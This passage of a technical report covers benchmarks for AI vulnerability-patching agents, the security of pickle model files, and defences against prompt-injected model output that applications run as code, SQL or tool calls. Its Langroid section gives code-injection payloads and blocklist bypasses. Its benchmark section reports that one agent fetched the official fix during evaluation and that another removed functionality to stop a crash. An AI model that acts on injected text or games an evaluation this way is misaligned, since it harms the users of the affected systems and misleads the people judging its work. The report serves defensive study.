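$B$ measures how many short sequences of code symbols the two patches share, and $B_w$ does the same with extra weight on keywords such as `if`. $M_{\mathrm{ast}}$ compares the structure of the surrounding code, and $M_{\mathrm{df}}$ compares how values flow through it. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 give a combined score of 0.80. The researchers count a patch as memorised if its combined score is above 0.75.

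By this measure, about 25% of the patches from three agents were memorised, compared with 11% when the same models worked without an agent's tools. The researchers suggest that seeing more of the code helps a model recall the fix. But people validated the threshold by judging whether patches were similar, not whether a model had memorised them. A missing bounds check may have only one natural fix, and an agent that understands the code better will find it more often. Le and colleagues also report that SEC-bench includes each project's full version history, where an agent might look up the fix. The 25% shows that published fixes are a real problem for SEC-bench scores, but the share that models recalled from training is uncertain.

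#### How the researchers built the tasks

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 projects, covering 16 types of weakness. The researchers chose old vulnerabilities that developers had fixed outside the crash stack. They reversed each fix to put the flaw back into the newest version of the project where this still worked. They then renamed variables, reordered blocks and rewrote loops in the surrounding code so that the old patch would no longer apply. They also wrote a reference fix for each task by hand, because some official fixes didn't remove the root cause. One, for example, stopped the PoC only by changing how the test program read its input.

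This nearly eliminated patches that resembled the originals. For the same three agents or model families, between 0% and 1.4% of PatchBench patches scored above 0.75.

A patch had to stop the original proof-of-concept exploit and its variants, cause no new errors on legitimate inputs, produce the same outputs as the reference fix, and pass the project's tests. The researchers tested 11 agents, with a $5 limit per task. Atlantis, which runs four groups of agents at once, had a $20 limit.

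| Agent | Stopped one PoC | Stopped all PoCs | Behaved correctly | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
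| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

On average, agents stopped the original proof of concept (PoC) in 83.1% of tasks but solved 45.3%, so scoring by that one PoC overstated success by a factor of 1.83. Scoring this way also changed the ranking. GPT-5 in OpenHands was fourth at stopping the PoC but eighth at solving tasks, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stopped the PoC in far fewer tasks.

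Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 increased its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, so money wasn't the main obstacle, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed later checks, 41 put an incomplete guard near where the program crashed. In another task, Buttercup prevented an overflow in nDPI, a network traffic analyser, by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

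Removing the output comparison would have raised scores by 8.1 percentage points on average. The researchers read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, and all 18 were wrong. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the root cause in place, which puts Codex's real score nearer 55%. But the researchers chose flaws that are hard to locate from the crash, so agents would probably do better on a typical mix of bugs.

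### Why scores from different benchmarks can't be compared

Vul4J is a collection of Java vulnerabilities, each with a test that exploits it. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a Gemini Flash model write five patches for each of 64 Vul4J vulnerabilities. (The paper gives the version as both 2.0 and 3.0.) Of 319 patches, 79 (24.8%) passed both the exploit test and the functional tests, 164 failed both, 42 didn't compile, and one removed the flaw but broke something else. The remaining 33 were the most dangerous, because they passed every functional test but left the program exploitable.

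The 164 patches may have been better than they sound, because the median patch passed 99.9% of the human-written fix's tests and a single failure was enough to count as breaking the program. If the test suite included the exploit test, some patches may have failed both checks because of that one test.

Success also depended on the type of flaw. The model fixed infinite loops 45% of the time but never fixed a flaw classed as poor input validation, although 95% of its patches for those flaws compiled. In the AIxCC final, however, the flaws that no team repaired included infinite loops. Al-Maamari's model had a much easier task, because its prompt contained the vulnerable code and named the type of weakness.

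CWE-bench gives an agent much less help, providing only the code and a description of what an attacker might want. Its 250 tasks cover eight programming languages and 185 types of weakness. The agent has to find the planted flaws, which may be in several places, and fix them all without breaking the program's tests. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67.1% of attempts at an average cost of $1.85, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6% for $0.04. With four attempts at each task, Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once.

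| Test | What the model received | What counted as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench, run by Shen and colleagues | Crash report, PoC and build tools | One PoC stops working | 97.3% |
| CWE-bench | Code and threat model | Exploits fail and functional tests pass | 67.1% |
| Le and colleagues' 112 bugs | Bug report and build instructions | Developers' tests pass | 60.7% |
| PatchBench | Crash report, PoC and build tools | All PoCs fail, and outputs and tests are right | 59.2% |
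| Vul4J, run by Al-Maamari | Vulnerable code and type of weakness | Exploit test and functional tests pass | 24.8% |

The agents on CWE-bench had less information than those on PatchBench, yet the best one scored higher. The two benchmarks used different models, flaws, languages and checks, so the scores don't show that finding and fixing a flaw is easier than fixing a known one. The choice of checks alone can affect a score more than the choice of agent. Codex's PatchBench score is 97.2%, 81.7% or 59.2%, depending on which checks count.

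Small changes to the set-up also affect the results. When Le and colleagues gave one agent instructions for building and testing each project, the share of C and C++ bugs where it stopped the PoC rose from 72% to 92%, a difference of only five of the 25 bugs. For Go programs, showing the agent a readable PoC raised the share where it stopped the PoC from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share passing the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Showing the PoC made no difference for C and C++, where it was usually a file of unreadable bytes.

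Some agents found the answers. One with web access had downloaded the official fix by its fourth web request. Another searched the project's version history for an earlier related fix and copied its approach, as a human developer might have done. Other errors made agents look worse than they were. One agent wrote a correct fix but also added a test to a file that the developers' test changed. The evaluation software couldn't combine the two changes, so it recorded a failure. Conflicts like this affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run.

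Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for nine such problems. Each of the five designed for agents or commonly used with them had at least one.

### Judging a claimed success rate

Suppose a vendor says its tool fixes 95% of vulnerabilities, based on 200 bugs. A buyer could check the claim by following the steps below in order. They include four questions that *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests asking vendors.

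1. **Find out what the 95% is a share of.** It could be all the bugs, or only those for which the tool chose to submit a patch. Ask how the vendor counted timeouts, refusals and repeated attempts.
2. **Find out what counted as a fix.** If the only check was one PoC, treat the figure as an upper limit. Dividing it by 1.83 would be a mistake, because that ratio comes from one set of unusually difficult bugs, and across the 11 agents it ranged from about 1.6 to 2.3.
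3. **Compare what the tool received with what it will have in use.** A tool tested with crash reports and build instructions may do much worse on a bare description of a problem.
4. **Ask whether it could have seen the answers.** Bugs fixed after the model's training ended are the safest test, with no web access and no version history beyond the faulty version.
5. **Allow for chance.** PatchBench's top three agents differ by 2.4 points, but with 213 tasks each score has a margin of error of almost 7 points.
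6. **Have an expert read a random sample of the accepted patches.** If 15 of 50 are wrong, the estimated share of bugs fixed correctly is $0.95 \times 0.70$, or about 67%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 79%.
7. **Try the tool on the buyer's own old bugs.** The buyer can remove the fixes and later history, then run the developers' tests on the tool's patches. Twenty bugs won't give a precise rate, but they will show which kinds of mistake the buyer's reviewers need to look for.

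## Securing model files and the libraries that load them

A correct patch for the layer-name bug would stop attacks on one parser. But if the publisher saved the chatbot's model as a pickle file, an attacker doesn't need a parser bug, because whoever makes a pickle file can choose which Python functions run while the model loads.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

When a program saves an object with pickle, the object can supply a function and the arguments that will recreate it, and pickle writes both into the file. When the file is loaded, pickle calls the function and uses the result as the rebuilt object. In a harmless file, the function might create a tensor (a grid of numbers) from stored weights. An attacker can name a different function, and the rest of the file can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

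Python's developers can't patch this, because pickle works by calling functions. Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about it to 2011. New models use pickle less than old ones. *DITTO* examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle models in 9.3% of them. But older files are still heavily used. In March 2025, repositories that offered only pickle models had over 400 million downloads a month.

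### Comparing the defences

#### Scanners

The scanners PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and ModelScan read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and check the functions named there against lists of dangerous ones. They take about a fifth of a second per file and don't change how users load their models.

The lists are never complete, because Python and its libraries contain many functions that can run a command indirectly. Harmless models also use some of the listed functions. For example, many YOLO image-recognition models use `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. *DITTO* inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious in any of them.

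Two newer tools examine what a function does in the particular file. *DITTO* traces the instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then uses a language model to judge the steps around each suspicious function. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which loads and runs the model in a separate process. It records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a password file and then connecting to another computer.

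Kellas and colleagues published a set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models that several teams have since used. The table combines Kellas and colleagues' results for the two restricted loaders (explained in the next part) with Ali and Case's results for the other tools.

| Defence | What it checks | Malicious files stopped, of 84 | Harmless files accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 75 | 236 |
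| PickleScan | Lists of dangerous and safe functions | 79 | 236 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and signs of known flaws | 82 | 161 |
| ModelShield | Behaviour while the model runs | 47 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One list of allowed functions and classes | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | A list of allowed functions and classes for each library | 84 | 201 |

ModelShield's score understates how well it performs. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran but did only harmless things, such as printing a message, and it caught five others once the researchers had installed the packages those files needed. One of the 84 files contains no attack, so the two loaders that stopped it raised false alarms.

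Scanners can also fail to read a file, and published detection rates may leave out these failures. Of the 92 malicious files in *DITTO*'s larger benchmark, ModelScan couldn't scan nine and missed 8.4% of the rest, so it flagged only 76, or 83%. It is safer to reject a file if its scan fails. Hugging Face labelled two malicious models in the Skops format "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported the format, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

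False alarms are the other problem, because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine and had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield caught it. PickleScan detected 56% of the 41 and ModelScan 29%. (The 41 are the models that ModelShield flagged, so they can't show how many it missed.)

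At that rate, 10,000 Hugging Face uploads would include about four malicious models. On *DITTO*'s benchmark, PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it scanned, which would mean about 2,900 false alarms in 10,000 uploads. *DITTO* wrongly flagged 0.7%, or about 70 in 10,000, and missed none of the 92 malicious files. Most of the harmless files in the benchmark were ones that Hugging Face had failed to scan or had wrongly labelled unsafe, so ordinary uploads would probably cause fewer false alarms. *DITTO*'s results also depend on its language model, and it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

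A scanner can instead flag everything outside a list of safe functions, as Trail of Bits' Fickling does. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes changes to suit AI models, but *DITTO* found that the default settings still flagged 99.5% of harmless files. The default list allows only a few of Python's built-in types, and most models need more.

#### Loaders that allow only listed classes

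A restricted loader imports and calls only what is on its allowlist, so it doesn't have to detect attacks. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), `torch.load` has worked this way by default since version 2.6, through the setting `weights_only=True`. The list covers what is needed to load a file of plain tensors. Developers can add classes to it or turn the restriction off.

PyTorch's developers warn that the restricted loader doesn't prevent a file from using up the machine's resources, and that memory corruption might still be possible. The loader also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 15.4% had at least one model that the default list would block. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, turned off the restriction to make their models load, so people who use flair lose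 the protection without choosing to.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes a separate list for each library. It starts from the source code of the model's class, adds the types of the class's attributes, then the types of their attributes, and so on. It also collects the functions that these classes use to rebuild themselves. A file may import some classes without calling them, so PickleBall keeps one list of permitted imports and a shorter list of permitted calls. If a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes an empty object and stops the program only if something tries to use it. Making the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library.

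All 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader rejected in the test came from four of the 16 libraries. PickleBall loaded 46 of these but failed to load two models that PyTorch's loader had accepted, both from a library outside those four. A team that doesn't use those four libraries would have gained nothing from PickleBall in this test. With either loader, an attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

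#### Safer formats and signatures

A SafeTensors file holds only weights and cannot refer to a function. The code that uses the weights comes from a library the user already trusts. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed independent security audits. The main drawback is that someone has to convert old models, and any that contain custom Python objects need extra work. Publishers also often leave the pickle version next to the new file, where an old program may still load it.

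*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* recommends cryptographic checks of where a model came from. A publisher can sign the file with a private key, and whoever downloads it can then verify that nobody has changed it since. This would reveal whether an attacker had swapped the file on a download server. It wouldn't help if the publisher were malicious or the attacker had stolen the key.

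The shop's best choice is a signed SafeTensors file. If the publisher offers only pickle, the engineers should use a restricted loader and convert the model to SafeTensors. A scanner is worth running too, but a clean result doesn't justify loading a file without restrictions.

### Converting a model to SafeTensors

1. **Load the file in isolation.** Use a container or virtual machine with no network connection, passwords or customer data. PyTorch's function `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` lists the functions and classes that the restricted loader would reject, although it can miss types that the file creates during loading. Allow only those that someone has checked. If the file still won't load, turn off the restriction, but only in a virtual machine that can be deleted afterwards.
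2. **Write the tensors to the new format.** Copy only the SafeTensors file out of the isolated machine. Configuration files and the code that defines the model should come from a trusted source.
3. **Compare the tensors.** Names, shapes, number types and values should all match exactly, because the conversion only copies numbers.
4. **Compare the outputs.** Run both versions on the same test inputs, on the same hardware and with random features switched off. Identical weights can still give slightly different outputs, because a processor may add numbers in a different order.
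5. **Remove the old loading path.** Delete the pickle file and any code that falls back to it when the new file is missing. Bandit's *B614*, a rule in a static analyser for Python, finds unsafe `torch.load` calls. Setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` makes every remaining `torch.load` call use the restricted loader.

For a file that contains only a table of named tensors, the first three steps need little code:

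```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import load_file, save_file

old = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True, map_location="cpu")
save_file({k: v.clone().contiguous() for k, v in old.items()},
          "model.safetensors")
new = load_file("model.safetensors")

assert old.keys() == new.keys()
for k in old:
    assert old[k].dtype == new[k].dtype
    assert torch.equal(old[k], new[k])
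```

The `clone` call is there because two names can refer to the same numbers in memory, which `save_file` doesn't accept.

For the chatbot, the engineers could run 200 old customer messages through both versions and compare the scores that the model gives to each possible next word. A reasonable tolerance for a model with 32-bit weights is

$$|y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{old}}| \le 10^{-5} + 10^{-4}\,|y_{\text{old}}|.$$

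If the old score is 2.5, this allows a difference of 0.00026, so 2.5001 passes and 2.5010 fails. Comparing scores is better than comparing replies, because a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. If the tensors matched but this step fails, the cause is usually a different setting outside the weights.

If the engineers had to turn off the restriction in step 1, malicious code could have changed the weights or faked the comparison. The new file still can't run code, but its weights may not be the ones the publisher trained.

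### Two loading flaws and their fixes

CVE-2024-11394 was a flaw in one of the Transformers library's scripts for importing models from other systems. The script, which converts old models from a system called Trax, opened files without checking them. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. To exploit it, an attacker would have to persuade someone to open a malicious file.

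According to Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting transformers package, versions [,4.48.0)* (2024), the transformers maintainers considered the flaw limited to accessory conversion scripts. From version 4.48.0, they left those scripts out of the released package instead of rewriting the flawed one, but kept them in the source code. This protects people who install the library normally, few of whom need the scripts. Anyone who runs the scripts from the source code still needs an isolated machine. In December 2025, OSV's *PYSEC-2025-217* (2025) recorded the same kind of flaw in the library's conversion of another model, X-CLIP.

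CVE-2024-12029 was easier to exploit. InvokeAI is a program for generating images, and its server could download and install a model from any web address. In versions 5.3.1 to 5.4.2, anyone who could reach the server could make it load a malicious file, without logging in. OffSec's *CVE-2024-12029* (2025) gives the severity as 9.8 and shows the code before and after the fix. In simplified form, the fixed code is:

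```python
def read_model(path, scan=True):        # scan was False before
    if scan:
        result = scan_file(path)
        if result.infected_files != 0:
            raise Exception("possible malware")
        if result.scan_err:             # new check
            raise Exception("scan failed")
    return torch.load(path)
```

The old version had a scanner, but it was off by default. It also accepted files that the scanner had failed to read. Version 5.4.3 corrected both mistakes but left the `torch.load` call unchanged, so a malicious file that gets past the scanner can still run code on versions of PyTorch older than 2.6. OffSec recommends adding `weights_only=True` to the call, which would have fixed the root cause but might have blocked some older models.

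### Memory and input-handling flaws in the libraries

PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries for training and running models, run most of their computation in C++ and GPU code behind a Python interface. Even a file of plain numbers can cause a memory error in this code. PyTorch's documentation warns about sparse tensors, which save space by storing only the positions and values of the cells that aren't zero. Suppose a file describes a 3-by-3 grid, with cells numbered 0 to 8, and gives a value for row 5, column 0. The program calculates the cell number as $5 \times 3 + 0 = 15$. If it doesn't check the position first, it writes outside the grid's memory. SafeTensors and the restricted loader would both accept this file, because the positions are ordinary numbers.

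A fuzzer for these libraries works better if it starts from valid calls in the documentation or tests and changes the arguments, because the Python interface rejects most random bytes. It can try empty tensors, negative sizes, mismatched shapes and indices past the end. AddressSanitizer catches invalid memory writes in the C++ code, but GPU memory needs a different checker. The fuzzer can also run each call on both the CPU and the GPU and compare the results within a tolerance, which finds wrong answers that don't cause a crash.

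Many of the crashes aren't vulnerabilities, because someone who can call any PyTorch function can usually run code on the machine already. The sparse-tensor error becomes a vulnerability when an outsider supplies the positions, for instance in an uploaded model or a request to a server.

Servers such as vLLM, which runs language models for many users at once, also have to withstand hostile requests, because one request that stalls the server can stop the service for everyone. CVE-2025-5197, the flaw in Transformers' parsing code mentioned earlier, has a similar effect. It doesn't misuse memory, so a fuzzer would need a time limit to detect it.

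It is hard to say how common these flaws are in the numerical libraries alone. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 records for 230 components, or about 13 per component, but the components also include web interfaces and tools for building agents. Path traversal, resource exhaustion and weaknesses in handling web requests are common among the 75 flaws in language-model software that need no action by the model, much as they are in ordinary software. Memory errors may be under-represented, because developers often fix a crash without requesting a CVE number.

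Agents' record on other C and C++ programs is the best guide to how well they would repair these memory errors, and the top agent solved 59.2% of PatchBench's C and C++ tasks. Machine-learning libraries have large test suites, which should catch more patches that break normal behaviour. But an operation often has separate CPU and GPU versions, so an agent that patches only the version that crashed may leave the other vulnerable. Stalls are likely to be harder to repair than memory errors, since the AIxCC finalists all failed on the same four infinite loops.

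### What a safe file can still contain

Using a safe file format does not reveal what a model's weights have learned. Kellas and colleagues exclude tampered weights from the threats PickleBall addresses, and none of the other defences here detects them either.

Securing the model file would not fix the poisoned message filter from the first section. Its weight of −1.2 on the trigger word is an ordinary number, so the publisher can store it in SafeTensors and sign the file, which will load without calling any functions. If the shop's engineers convert the filter from pickle themselves, the tensor comparison will confirm that the −1.2 is unchanged. A database command containing the trigger word will still get through. To find that fault, the engineers have to check the model's behaviour against a specification.

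## Fixing applications that act on a language model's output

A customer can get other people's addresses from the chatbot by asking for every order placed that day, even if the model's weights are exactly the ones its publisher trained. The fault is in the application, which runs any query the model writes. This is an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, because the attack works only through what the model outputs or decides.

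An engineer can tell such a flaw from an ordinary one in AI software by asking whether the attack would work if the model never ran. Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, had a file-handling flaw, CVE-2024-7034, that an attacker could exploit through ordinary requests to its server. The attack doesn't involve the model, so the usual repairs apply. The same is true of malicious model files, which do their damage during loading, before the model runs.

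### From an attacker's text to a dangerous operation

In the shop's chatbot, an attack passes through five steps:

1. The attacker writes text that the model will read, either in the chat or somewhere less obvious, such as a product review.
2. The application combines the text with the shop's instructions and sends everything to the model.
3. The model follows the attacker's text and writes a harmful query, tool call or reply.
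4. The application passes this output to a database, a tool or a web page.
5. The operation runs with the application's rights, which are usually much wider than the attacker's.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Engineers can make it less likely to work through training or firmer instructions, but they can't prevent it completely. SQL injection has a reliable fix because a database can receive the command separately from the user's text, whereas a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an expert at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that for a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

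Suppose better training cuts the success rate of injected instructions to 1%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 500 variations succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

Developers repairing such an application have to assume that an attacker chose every word of the model's output, and limit what that output can do. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns that the harm from prompt injection can be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. According to an NCSC expert in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, a language model may be the wrong choice for an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

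### The LiLCVE study

Ma and colleagues built a dataset, LiLCVE, to measure how severe these flaws are and how well agents repair them. They took the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, and searched three vulnerability databases for records about them. The GitHub Advisory Database returned 1,489 records, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) 550, and Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) 1,751. Merging duplicates left 2,888 records.

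Five security researchers independently labelled every record, tracing how the attacker's input reached the vulnerable operation, and then discussed their disagreements. They found that 2,772 of the flaws were unrelated to language models. The other 116 were the 75 conventional flaws in language-model software and the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities mentioned earlier. The researchers left doubtful cases out of the LLM-in-the-loop group, so 41 may be an undercount.

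Critical severity ratings were given to 51.2% of the 41 flaws, a larger share than in any group the researchers compared them with. The size of the gap is unclear, since the paper's abstract puts the difference from other flaws in language-model software at 15.5 percentage points and its main text puts it at 28.8. The ratings are probably high because about two-thirds of the 41 are code injection or similar weaknesses, which often let an attacker take over a machine.

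#### The repair experiment

The researchers paired five repair tools (OpenHands, SWE-agent, Aider, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). Each of the 20 pairings received the code and a description of the flaw, but no information about the official fix. AutoCodeRover and Agentless work only on Python, so they attempted only 35 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 50 of the other 75.

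For each flaw, the researchers turned the proof-of-concept exploit into several variants. They kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the fixed one. They kept a functional test only if both versions passed it. They counted a patch as successful if it compiled, stopped every variant and passed every functional test. The tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model. This makes the results repeatable and focuses the tests on whether the application stays safe after an attacker has fooled the model.

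On average, the pairings repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 36.6% of the other 75. The difference is 10.8 percentage points (the paper writes 10.8%), which makes the repair rate for LLM-in-the-loop flaws about 30% lower. The paper also reports a gap of 15.5 points from conventional software, but the evidence for it is much weaker because it relies on published scores for only seven pairings, six of them from SWE-bench, a set of ordinary GitHub issues.

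Some of the 10.8-point gap may come from differences between the two groups of flaws. Before adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for LLM-in-the-loop flaws as for other flaws. After the researchers adjusted for every factor they considered, including programming language, severity and year, the ratio rose to 0.78, but they give no margin of error. One likely reason for the remaining gap is that LLM-in-the-loop flaws need bigger fixes. The developers' own patches changed a median of 43 lines for these flaws, compared with 14 for the others.

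The gap almost disappeared for the best pairing, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, which repaired 22 of the 41 (54%) and 42 of the 75 (56%). The type of flaw made a much larger difference in the totals for all 20 pairings.

| What the application does with the output | Flaws | Successful repairs | Pairings with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or an expression | 20 | 135 of 400 (34%) | 0 |
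| Runs it as a database query | 7 | 16 of 132 (12%) | 9 |
| Lets it choose a tool or the tool's inputs | 7 | 12 of 116 (10%) | 12 |
| Displays it | 4 | 5 of 64 (8%) | 15 |
| Parses it or passes it to a handler | 3 | 33 of 60 (55%) | 1 |

Sixteen of the 20 pairings scored zero in at least one of the three middle categories. A zero on display flaws is weak evidence about any one pairing, because there were only four such flaws, two of them in Python, but 5 successes in 64 attempts is still a poor result. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents do better on generated code because the dangerous call, such as `eval`, is easy to find.

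Most failed patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. Of 571 failed attempts, 219 produced a patch that kept the program working but left it exploitable, and 120 produced one that stopped the attack but broke legitimate use. The paper reports that 72.3% of generated patches passed only one of the two kinds of test, but its counts give about 72% only for failed attempts that produced a patch. If successful patches are included, the share is about half.

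### Three ways to repair Langroid

Langroid is a Python framework for building applications on language models. One of its agents answers questions about a collection of documents. When a question needs a calculation, the model writes an expression for pandas, a Python library for working with tables, in a field called `dataframe_calc`. Langroid then passed this expression to a function that runs text as code. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-46725 Detail*, an attacker could use this to run commands on the host machine. In simplified form, with Python's own `eval` in place of the pandas version:

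```python
def compute(df, calc):            # the model wrote calc
    return eval(calc, {"df": df})
```

Suppose the table `df` lists deliveries to the shop. When asked for the average cost per supplier, the model writes `df.groupby("supplier")["cost"].mean()`, and the function returns the right numbers. But one of the documents might contain an instruction to write `__import__("os").system(...)` instead, with a shell command in the brackets. The function would run that command on the shop's server.

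The quickest patch is a blocklist that rejects any expression containing `import`, `system`, `exec` or `eval`. It also rejects harmless questions about a column called `import_date`. An attacker can get past it with Python code that builds a forbidden word from two halves at runtime.

**The program can parse the expression and allow only listed operations.** Parsing produces a syntax tree, which shows every call and variable in the expression without running it. Langroid's developers chose this repair in version 0.53.15. Langroid's *Code Injection Protection with full_eval Flag* describes a check that permits common table methods such as `groupby` and `sort_values`, limits how many calls an expression can chain, and blocks every variable except the table. The check may also block legitimate uses of `query`, or of `apply` with a custom function. Developers who need these can turn the check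 off by setting `full_eval=True`.

**Remove the evaluation.** The model can instead fill in a form with three fields, and the program does the calculation itself:

```python
ALLOWED = {"mean", "sum", "count", "max"}

def compute(df, operation, column, group_by):
    if operation not in ALLOWED:
        raise ValueError("operation not allowed")
    if column not in df.columns or group_by not in df.columns:
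        raise ValueError("no such column")
    return getattr(df.groupby(group_by)[column], operation)()
```

No text from the model runs as code, but the assistant can answer only the kinds of questions its developers planned for.

| Request | Block strings | Allow listed operations | Remove the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per supplier | Works | Works | Works |
| Latest `import_date` per supplier | Fails | Works | Works |
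| Cost plus 20% tax, with a custom function | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Attack that contains `import` and `system` | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Attack that builds those words from halves | Runs | Stopped | Stopped |

The middle repair can be bypassed if the code that checks the tree has flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-25481 Detail*, published in February 2026, describes a way around Langroid's check. One function returned "false" for an invalid value when it should have stopped with an error. The check also let expressions read Python's internal attributes, whose names start with two underscores. An attacker could chain permitted methods to reach `eval` again. The bypass had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the original flaw.

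Another problem followed in July. Even with `full_eval=True`, Langroid tried to contain the expression by giving `eval` an empty set of local variables. Attack code could still use Python's built-in functions, because they don't come from the local variables. OSV's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) gives this flaw the maximum severity of 10.

For a shop assistant that answers a dozen kinds of question, the best choice is to stop evaluating the model's expressions altogether. Data analysts need more freedom, so their tool could keep the list of permitted operations and run each expression in a separate container with no network connection, no passwords and only the table that expression needs. An attacker who got past the check would then gain little, though they could still falsify the answer.

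### Repairs for the other kinds of output

#### Database queries

Langroid's developers had similar trouble with an agent that writes SQL. OSV's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026) reports that an attacker could run programs on the database server if the agent's database account had powerful rights. In version 0.63.0, the developers allowed only `SELECT` statements, which read data, and added a blocklist of dangerous patterns. According to the GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-50180* (2026), the list left out a family of PostgreSQL functions that read files on the server. The developers added the missing names, but the new patterns matched a name only if an opening bracket came straight after it. OSV's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026) reports that an attacker could get past them by putting quotation marks around the name or adding a comment between the name and the bracket.

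A database account without the right to run programs or read server files would have blocked these PostgreSQL attacks, however the attacker wrote them. The SQLite database has no user accounts, but it can be set to refuse specific operations. In CVE-2024-12911, model-written SQL in the LlamaIndex framework could use SQLite's `ATTACH DATABASE` command to create files. One repair agent in Ma and colleagues' experiment blocked the word "attach", which also rejected harmless queries that used it as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead set SQLite to refuse the attach operation itself.

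Allowing only `SELECT` statements wouldn't help the shop, because a query that fetches everyone's addresses is a `SELECT`. The shop's engineers should write the query themselves and let the model supply only the order number:

```python
db.execute("SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
           (order_id, session.customer_id))
```

The customer number comes from the login, so the model can't change it. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends parameterised queries like this one for all database operations that involve model output, but they protect only the values in a query. If customers' questions are too varied for prepared queries, the model has to write whole queries, and the database should let the model's account read only the rows that belong to the logged-in customer.

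#### Tool calls

Suppose the chatbot can also issue refunds by calling `refund(order_id, amount)`. A customer might persuade the model to refund someone else's order, or to refund £900 on a £30 purchase. Removing the tool would stop honest customers from getting refunds through the chatbot, so the code inside `refund` should instead check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the amount is no more than they paid.

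Some harmful calls would pass both checks, such as a refund for goods the customer has kept. The application can therefore require a member of staff to approve any refund above, say, £50. If staff have to approve every small refund too, they will probably stop reading the requests. The application should build the approval screen from the actual order number and amount, because an attacker who controls the model could also control its summary of the request.

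#### Text on a web page

A chatbot's reply can contain HTML, and a browser will run any script in it. Developers can fix this by encoding the output, as for product reviews, or by using a sanitizer that removes scripts and keeps harmless formatting. (This sanitizer cleans text, unlike the sanitizers used in fuzzing, which check memory.) Encoding is safer, but it shows bold text and links as raw code.

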